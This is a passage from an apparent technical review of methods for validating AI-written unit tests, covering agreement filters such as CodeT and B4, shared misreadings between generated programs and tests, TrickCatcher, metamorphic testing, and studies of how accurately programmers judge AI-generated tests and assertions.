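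The last column is calculated from the others. Of 100 tests that GPT-5 mini wrote for LBPP, 77 were valid, and the filter kept about 74 of those. Since 84% of the kept tests were valid, the filter must have kept about 88 in all, including about 14 of the 23 invalid ones. So it removed most of the invalid tests from Gemma, the weakest model, but fewer than half of those from GPT-5 mini on the same tasks. One possible reason, which Taherkhani and colleagues didn't test, is that a stronger model makes fewer random slips, so a larger share of its mistakes are misreadings that also affect its programs.

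Filtering lowered the false-alarm rate f of a single test from 23–49% to 9–16%. For example, suppose that Qwen3-Coder's valid tests for BigCodeBench-Hard fail on a certain kind of defective program 20% of the time, while its invalid tests always fail. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6 before filtering and 3.0 after. At a base rate of 10%, a failing test would raise the chance of a defect to 15% before filtering and 25% after.

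Agreement contributed more to validity than voting or the checks on the programs. When the researchers removed both and had Qwen3-Coder write each test and program in one go, the agreement step still raised validity from 62% to 86% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 54% to 89% on LBPP. But the remaining tests caught fewer introduced defects, 54% instead of 67% on BigCodeBench-Hard. Without checked programs, the stand-in was also wrong more often, so the filter discarded more valid tests.

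### A score based on probability

CodeT's product and ConVerTest's square root are rules of thumb. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues instead derived a score from the model of programs and tests described earlier, in which correct programs pass every valid test and fail every invalid one. For each group, they assumed that only its programs are correct and only the tests it passes are valid, then calculated how well this assumption fits the whole table of passes and failures.

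The calculation needs four rates that nobody knows: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are valid, and how often wrong programs pass valid and invalid tests. B4 averages over the possible values of each rate. This gives a product of four Beta functions:

```
score = B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β)
        × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)

B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!   for whole numbers
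```

Here the group has x of the N programs and passes y of the M tests. The other programs pass n1 of their m1 runs on tests that the group passes, and n0 of their m0 runs on the remaining tests. A large α favours bigger groups. A large β penalises any explanation in which wrong programs often pass invalid tests, because Chen, Hong and colleagues found that this seldom happened on HumanEval.

Their example has four programs for adding two numbers and five tests. The two correct programs pass the same three tests. One wrong program passes four tests and the other passes two. With α = β = 10, the wrong programs score 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the correct pair scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the higher of those two scores.

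In experiments with five models, B4 chose correct programs up to 12% more often on average than the best older rule, and up to 50% more often on problems with few correct programs. (Both are relative improvements.)

Cai's exact calculation never changed B4's choice at the default settings. Across 80 other settings, on a second collection of results, it changed only 85 of 107,600 choices.

### When several programs share a mistake

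All three scores use agreement between programs as evidence that they are correct, which makes sense only if their mistakes are largely independent. Suppose a model writes eight programs for `lower_median`, and five average the two middle values. It also writes nine tests. Four use odd-length lists, for which both readings of the specification give the same answer. Of the five with even-length lists, three expect the lower middle value and two expect the average.

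| | Five programs that average | Three correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| CodeT | 5 × 6 = 30 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| ConVerTest | 6 × √5 = 13.4 | 7 × √3 = 12.1 |
| B4, with α = β = 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The wrong group scores higher under every scoring method, although most of the tests that distinguish the two groups are valid. The filter keeps the two tests that expect an average and discards the three that contradict them. Correct code fails both of the remaining tests, and the person who sees the failures never learns that the model also wrote tests with the right answer.

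B4 favors the wrong group most strongly, giving it about a million times the score of the correct one. It treats each program's result on each test as an independent random event. Under that assumption, five wrong programs would be very unlikely to get identical results on all nine tests, but a single shared misreading is enough to produce them.

Writing more programs doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. With 800 programs, CodeT's scores would be 3,000 and 2,100. Chen, Hong and colleagues proved more generally that if correct programs are common enough, the chance that CodeT ranks a given wrong group above the correct one falls towards 0 as the number of programs grows. If correct programs are too rare, that chance rises towards 1. Choosing the programs that pass the most tests would have worked in this example, but it would have picked the wrong group for the threshold problem.

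Shared misreadings also occurred in the original CodeT experiments. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. This means adding the first and last numbers, but four programs added up the whole list. These four passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT chose the wrong group by 552 to 474, and ConVerTest's score would also have chosen it, by 276 to 274.

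An early OpenAI model wrote a correct program for 53 of 164 problems where CodeT nevertheless ranked another group of programs first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the problem description. The others had causes such as ambiguous wording, special cases that the tests did not cover, and missing import statements.

### How often newer models share mistakes

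In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured shared failures in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. They left out programs that failed a few basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, they would be expected to share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures by chance.

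On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. Asking the model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference, but using different models helped somewhat. Simulated majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, but only 24% to 27% when all the programs came from one model, as they do in CodeT and ConVerTest.

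These results probably overstate how often programs share a misreading. Some tests are harder than others, so many programs may fail them for unrelated reasons. Two programs can also fail the same test with different wrong answers, so no single wrong expected output would match both. But when Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they often found the same mistake behind different patterns of failure.

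How well a filter works also depends on whether a model's tests share mistakes with its programs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran these sets on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request. They could test the wrong programs only for projects where the model itself had produced one.

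| Model | Sets that failed on the correct program | Sets that failed on wrong programs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 57.8% | 83.5% | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 68.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.9% | 50.8% | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.1% | 13.0% | 0.3 |

(The first column of percentages and the ratios are calculated from the reported figures.)

Claude Fable 5's tests failed about three times as often on correct human code as on the wrong programs. One would expect this if the tests and the wrong programs came from the same misunderstanding. An agreement filter would tend to make this problem worse, because the wrong programs would agree with the wrong tests.

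The numbers are small because Fable 5 had produced wrong programs in only seven projects. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for its two rates, 36% to 52% and 1% to 29%, don't overlap. The intervals for GPT-5.6 do overlap, so its true ratio may be above 1. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, many of the failures on correct code may come from details that the specification left open.

### Separating the tests from the programs

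Starting a new conversation before writing tests is an easy way to remove one source of shared mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs that the same models had produced earlier. Tests written in the same conversation as the program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation with only the task description.

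As in Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's experiment, extra instructions or an added description did little to help models that could see the faulty code. Giving models only the description worked better, even when the researchers had made it vaguer.

Even with a new conversation, three-quarters of the faults remain undetected. Shared misunderstandings are one possible reason, but the researchers chose faults that few of the available tests exposed, so many of the models' tests may simply have missed them.

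*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanations. Running the second agent on a different model might also help, but the evidence is mixed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, had four models repair programs that had stopped working properly after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Each model also wrote test inputs, which the researchers used to check all four models' repairs. On the 21 tasks where every model supplied at least one usable input, an average of 16.1% of wrong repairs passed when the inputs came from the model that wrote the repair, compared with 18.7% when they came from another model. Using a different model to write the inputs therefore brought no visible benefit.

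Which model wrote the tests mattered more. About 8% of wrong repairs passed with inputs from GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the four models, compared with 19% to 25% with inputs from the others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with CodeT in 2022. When they gave a weak model tests from a stronger one, the share of simple Python problems it solved rose from 34.4% to 50.3%.

However, the experiment with repaired programs provides little evidence about wrong expected outputs. The researchers got the expected outputs by running the original program on the old version of the software, so a model that misunderstood the task could choose unhelpful inputs but couldn't supply a wrong expected output. The comparison also covers only a few dozen wrong repairs per model, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues present their conclusion as a hypothesis.

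### What has followed CodeT

Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT in 2026, often alongside SRank, a 2024 method that also accounts for partial agreement between groups. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on programs from seven small open models, with ten programs per problem. The table shows the average share of problems for which each method picked a correct program.

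| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SRank | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| The same, without worked examples | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

CodeT's gain over a random choice was about four or five points here, compared with nearly 19 in its best result from 2022. Newer models write a correct program more often on the first attempt, which leaves less room for improvement.

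Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning groups programs by their behavior without using generated tests. It first runs the programs on the worked examples in the problem statement and drops any that fail. A tool then tries to solve for an input on which two programs give different results. If the tool finds none within its time limit, the two programs go into the same group. The method picks a program from the largest group.

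Without the worked examples, this method did slightly worse than CodeT, so its advantage apparently came from the examples people had supplied rather than from a better way of grouping programs. The examples also reduced the number of cases where most programs in the largest group were wrong, from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench.

Several other recent methods also add information. Cai describes a version of B4 that adjusts its settings using a small set of problems with known answers, and ExPairT-LLM, which obtains new comparisons between pairs of programs. Silva and Perera's BACE relies on worked examples from the problem statement. Cai doesn't compare how well these systems perform, and no single method has clearly replaced CodeT.

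For `lower_median`, one worked example in the specification would reverse the earlier result. If the specification said that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2, the five programs that average the two middle values would fail the example and be removed. The three correct programs would form the only group, and the two tests that expect an average would be discarded because no remaining program passes them.

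## Checking a failing test before accepting it

Filters based on agreement need many programs and tests, and some wrong tests get through anyway. A person who has only the code, its specification and one failing test can still learn a lot by asking five questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the test fail again when somebody else runs it?
2. Did it fail at the comparison, or before the code had returned a result?
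3. Does the code have to handle this input?
4. Does the specification require the expected output?
5. Does a calculation by hand, or an independent program, give the expected output?

Maaz and colleagues gave their bug-hunting agent a similar procedure for sorting its test failures. The agent tries to reproduce the failure with a short script, then assesses whether the input is realistic, whether the code is claimed to have the property being tested, and whether the failure would affect real users.

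The table applies the five questions to the four tests that the defective `lower_median` fails.

| Question | Test 1: `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 | Test 2: `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5 | Test 3: `[]` gives 0 | Test 4: import missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails again? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where? | At the comparison | At the comparison | Inside the function | Before the function runs |
| Input allowed? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
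| Output required? | Yes | No, the answer is 2 | No | Yes |
| Independent result | 2, like the test | 2, like the code | An error, like the code | 2, like the test |

Only test 1 can be accepted. The second question rules out test 4, and the fourth rules out test 2. Test 3 can't be judged until someone decides what the function is for. With the corrected function, test 5 would fail instead, and the fourth question would rule it out because the specification requires 2 and the test expects 1.

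### Running the test and locating the failure

A rerun takes seconds, and it can reveal that the test doesn't fail at all. One of the reports that Maaz and colleagues sent to maintainers, about the dates of Easter in python-dateutil, has this problem. The agent included the test that had supposedly exposed the bug. But the test ignores every error that occurs while it checks a date, and Python treats a failed assertion as an error, so the test passes whatever dates the function returns. (A separate script in the report did show the disputed dates.)

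Genuine failures don't always reappear when a test is rerun, either. The agent's script for the negative random numbers in NumPy fixes the seed, the starting value from which the computer generates its random numbers, so every run draws the same ones. Without a fixed seed, a reader could rerun the test, see it pass and wrongly dismiss a genuine failure.

The rerun also has to use the real code, not an imitation like those that some agents wrote in Zhao, Yang and colleagues' experiment.

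The error output is usually enough to answer the second question. Python labels tests 3 and 4 as errors and lists the lines that led to each one. For test 4, the list ends in the test file, at a name that Python doesn't recognise. For test 3, it ends inside `lower_median`, where the function tries to read an element from an empty list. So only test 3 provides evidence about the function's behaviour. Adding the missing import turns test 4 into test 1, so a test with a broken set-up may be worth repairing.

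### Comparing the test with the specification

The specification of `lower_median` doesn't cover empty lists, so the reader of test 3 has to look at the code that calls the function. If every caller checks for an empty list first, the crash never happens in use, and Maaz and colleagues instruct the agent to treat such a failure as a false alarm. If some caller does pass an empty list, the crash matters to users, but nothing establishes that the function should return 0.

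To answer the fourth question, the reader needs the sentence that determines the expected output. For test 2, that sentence requires the lower of the two middle elements, so 2.5 is incorrect.

An AI system can often supply this sentence. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran Maaz and colleagues' agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They had other models trace the rules behind 500 of the agent's tests. These models found the rule in documentation for about 78% of the tests and in the code for another 14%. If an AI system can't point to a passage that states the rule, it may have invented the requirement, which was the most common fault in Taherkhani and colleagues' sample of invalid tests.

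Working out the answer independently usually takes the longest, though not for a three-element list. Python's `median_low` can compute the expected result for `lower_median`, but the reader has to choose the right function, because `median` returns 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and would wrongly confirm test 2. The independent answer may also match neither the test nor the code, as with the earlier test that expected 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`.

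A reader can sometimes check a test's expected result without checking the code that computed it. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that an AI agent wrote for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. To compute the expected times, the agent wrote its own 92-line model of the scheduling rules. The test failed on a schedule for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, because cronie also listed midnight on Monday. A reader doesn't need to read the model to see that Monday shouldn't be listed, because every second day from Sunday is Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

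### Crashes and rules that must always hold

Some tests don't rely on a prediction of the exact output, so a wrong prediction can't be why they fail. The simplest case is a crash. Naziri and colleagues found that the Clang compiler crashed on a short program that used a documented feature with one particular type of number. A compiler should never crash, so nobody had to work out the correct output.

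A test that misuses the code can crash even when the code has no defect. In *CKGFuzzer* (2024), a language model wrote small programs that feed random data to software libraries. They caused 199 distinct crashes, and an automatic analysis attributed 168 of these (84%) to mistakes in the AI-written programs, such as passing the library an invalid memory address. The analysis counted unclear cases as misuse, but the researchers checked a tenth of the 168 by hand and agreed each time. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023), which used a similar approach, reports that 33 of 49 crashes (67%) were new, genuine bugs. The share of crashes that reveal real bugs evidently depends heavily on how well the generated programs use the library.

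Crashes are also only a small part of what can go wrong. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported to developers, 156 were wrong results that didn't stop the program.

A test can catch some wrong results by checking a rule that every correct answer obeys. Two such rules for `lower_median` are:

- The result is one of the elements of the list.
- At least half of the elements are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller.

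The defective function always obeys the first rule, because it picks an element. It breaks the second on `[3, 1, 2]`, where only one of the three elements is no larger than 1. A function that averages the middle values obeys the second rule but breaks the first on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. A function that returns the upper middle value obeys both, so passing these checks doesn't prove that the code is correct.

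A test failure is misleading if the code isn't supposed to follow the rule being tested, as with the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday. In another of Maaz and colleagues' reports, the agent tested a wrong rule but still found a real bug. The function `item_hash` turns data into short codes, and the agent's test required different lists to have different codes. The test failed because the function gave every list the same code. But the agent's proposed repair sorts a list's contents before computing the code, so `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` would still have the same code. The test is therefore invalid by the agent's own account of how the function should work.

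Tests that check general rules can still raise false alarms. Naziri and colleagues picked 30 of the agent's 627 distinct failures at random and judged only 9 (30%) to be genuine, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%. Some of these tests also computed an exact expected output, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of using rules. In their larger search for bugs, the researchers had a model discard suspected false alarms, then chose which of the remaining candidates to report and reproduced those before reporting them. Developers confirmed 109 of the 180 reports, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on 68.

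### Relations between runs and between programs

Another kind of test, metamorphic testing, compares several runs of the same code. T. Y. Chen introduced it in 1998. The standard example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin(x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still run the code on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and check that the results match.

For `lower_median`, changing the order of the list shouldn't change the result. The defective version returns 1 for `[3, 1, 2]` and 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`, so at least one answer is wrong, and the reader can tell this without knowing which. An incorrect function can still pass this test, such as one that always returns the largest element.

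Even a true mathematical relation can produce a false alarm, because computers round numbers. For x = 0, both sides of the sine relation should be 0, but Python gives about 0.00000000000000012 for one side because it stores only an approximation of π. A test that requires exact equality will fail. So will one that uses Python's `math.isclose` with its default settings, which allow a small difference relative to the size of the numbers but none when one of them is 0. In their instructions, Maaz and colleagues give the sine relation as an example and suggest `math.isclose` for comparing decimals, so an agent could follow both and report a bug in a correct function.

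A test can also compare two independent implementations. PostgreSQL, a database system, has one function that returns the value at a given position in a range of rows and another that lists all the values in the range. Naziri and colleagues' agent used both to get the first value. For one range that excluded tied rows, the list began with a value, but the single-value function returned nothing.

Such a disagreement doesn't show which implementation is wrong, and sometimes neither is. `median` and `median_low` return different results for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` because they are meant to compute different things. Compilers may also legitimately produce different results for a program whose behaviour the language standard leaves undefined. Agreement isn't conclusive either. The two PostgreSQL functions run on the same server, so a mistake in its row selection could affect both in the same way.

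### TrickCatcher

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to find bugs in programs that pass their existing tests. In its example, a program must decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty version only checks whether they add up to 17. It passes all four existing tests but wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8.

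Their system, TrickCatcher, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the specification and the program, and writes several new versions, repairing any bug it notices.
2. The system discards versions that fail the existing tests.
3. The model writes a small program that generates valid inputs.
4. The system runs the original program and the new versions on each input. If they all agree, it moves on to the next input.
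5. If any version disagrees with the original, the most common answer among those that disagree becomes the expected output.

The last step ignores every version that agrees with the original. Suppose three versions survive the existing tests. One compares the sorted numbers with 5, 5 and 7, one checks for a total of 17, and one checks for a total of at most 17. On the input 5, 4, 8, the first version correctly returns "no" and the other two return "yes". TrickCatcher takes "no" as the expected output and finds the bug, whereas a majority vote would have accepted the faulty program's "yes". Liu and colleagues chose this rule because a model that has read a faulty program often copies the bug into its own versions.

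They tested the system on 366 programs written by human programmers and 151 written by AI models, all with known bugs. The table shows each method's precision, here the share of failing tests that had a valid input and a correct expected output. The last two methods use ten new versions of each program.

| Method | Human-written, C++ | Human-written, Python | AI-written, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
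| Ask the model for a test that exposes the bug | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Majority vote among versions written from the specification | 61% | 70% | 90% |
| TrickCatcher | 70% | 78% | 83% |

TrickCatcher's recall, a measure of how much of the buggy behaviour its tests expose, was 29%, 29% and 37%, compared with 16%, 23% and 22% for the majority vote. The vote's higher precision on AI-written programs came with lower recall.

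These results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, TrickCatcher reached 90% precision and 44% recall on the AI-written programs. The 6% to 9% for simply asking the model is far below what recent models achieved in *VIBEPASS*.

Much of the gain came from using valid inputs. When the model wrote inputs directly from the specification, 40% of them broke the specification's rules. On the C++ programs, having the model write an input generator instead raised TrickCatcher's precision from 47% to 70%. A new version of the program could supply the correct expected output for a bug even if it had bugs of its own. Between 15% and 23% of the versions that did so gave a wrong answer on some other input.

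Every program in the table had a bug. Liu and colleagues also ran the methods on correct programs, the standard solutions to the problems in the AI-written set. TrickCatcher with ten versions averaged 5.0 false alarms, compared with 28.0 for the majority vote and 31.3 for asking the model directly.

Nearly all of the majority vote's false alarms (26.3 of the 28.0) came from invalid inputs. Only 1.7 had a wrong expected output, compared with all 5.0 of TrickCatcher's. TrickCatcher's false alarms increased from 2.6 with two versions to 5.0 with ten because, under its rule, each extra version is another chance for a wrong answer to contradict a correct program. Trusting the versions that disagree with the program makes sense mainly when the program probably has a bug.

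### How well people judge tests

The person asking these five questions can make mistakes too. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied TiCoder, a system that shows users AI-written tests before it shows them any code. If the user says a test is right, TiCoder removes the candidate programs that fail it.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks under different conditions. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. A language model had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one was the standard solution from a public set of programming problems.

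| What the participant did before seeing the programs | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Confirmed or rejected two tests | 0.84 |
| Supplied the expected output for two inputs | 0.64 |

Only the 0.84 differs significantly from the 0.40. Part of the improvement presumably came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers about the tests removed one or two of the five.

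One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test that expected 0 confirmed it. When the researchers hid the 0 and asked for the answer, half of the participants said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the mistake if the AI-written test had expected 3.

In another task, the function had to accept only lowercase words joined by an underscore, but the AI-written test expected it to accept "Hello_world". Everyone who saw this test rejected it. The capital letter makes the mistake easy to spot, so the result is weak evidence that people would catch a subtler mistake.

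*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) suggests that programmers often fail to recognise when an AI-written assertion is wrong. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions, each giving a general condition that the function's result should satisfy, and decided whether each assertion was right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

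Programmers approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If half of all assertions are correct, approval raises the chance that a particular one is correct to only 59%. More experienced programmers did no better. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it.

Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of an assertion's meaning, people were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with a complete one.

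The hardest assertion to reject was about a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Only 10% of participants noticed that the assertion was wrong. It expects `[1, 1]` for the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, although the right answer is `[1]`. A failing unit test would show `[1]` beside `[1, 1]` for this input, which would probably make the mistake much easier to see. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and used a concrete counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong. So the 49% may be too pessimistic for unit tests, which always come with a concrete input.

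*Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017) reports an older experiment that did use concrete tests. In it, 54 graduate students judged tests from a conventional generator that records whatever the code does. Some of the code contained planted faults, so some tests expected the wrong behaviour. The median student accepted 33% of these faulty tests and rejected 25% of the correct ones, and only two students judged all 15 of their tests correctly. Students spent roughly 100 seconds on each test, not counting time spent reading the rest of the code. More than half misjudged a test that expected an error, because the method's description didn't mention the error and they would have had to infer it from another part of the program.

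None of these experiments gave people a failing AI-written test and asked whether the code or the test was at fault, so there is little direct evidence on whether people trust such failures too readily. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists 12 ways engineers might rely too much on AI testing tools, including accepting weakly supported expected results that the tools generate. The list comes from theory, and Enoiu acknowledges that it is not based on case studies.

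### A failing test compared with a written criticism

Without direct evidence, the main reason to prefer a failing test to a written criticism is that it leaves the reader less work. Someone who reads that `lower_median` "mishandles unsorted lists" has to think of an unsorted list, run the function and work out the right answer. Test 1 supplies the list and the answer, and the computer runs the function and compares the results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on how people use automated advice, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. By the same reasoning, a test with a short input should help people avoid mistakes.

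One objection to relying on a failing test is that it doesn't include a reason for its expected output. The reader has to guess where the 2.5 in "2 != 2.5" came from, however precise the message looks. A written criticism can be easier to refute. If the AI system had written that the function "should average the two middle values", a reader could reject the claim by comparing it with the specification, without running any code.

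The harder the expected output is to check, the more the reader needs a reason for it. If the output is three numbers, the reader can work them out in seconds and hardly needs a reason. If it is an exact 200-line report, checking every line could take as long as writing the function, so the reader will probably trust the AI system or give up. Meta's engineers avoided much of this work because they only had to say whether they had expected a change in behaviour, but that approach requires an older version of the code and someone who knows what the change was for.

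*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its answer. A reader can do this by covering the test's expected output and working it out first. Participants in Fakhoury and colleagues' study often got the output wrong when they had to work it out themselves, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck both answers, not proof that the test is wrong.

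An AI system can also supply the missing reason along with the test. Maaz and colleagues required each of their agent's reports to include the failing test, the smallest failing input, a short script and an explanation of why the behaviour is a bug. Even a wrong explanation can be useful, because it lets maintainers see the mistaken assumption and correct it. In the Easter report, the agent wrote that Easter always falls on a Sunday "by definition", which was wrong for the calendar in question.
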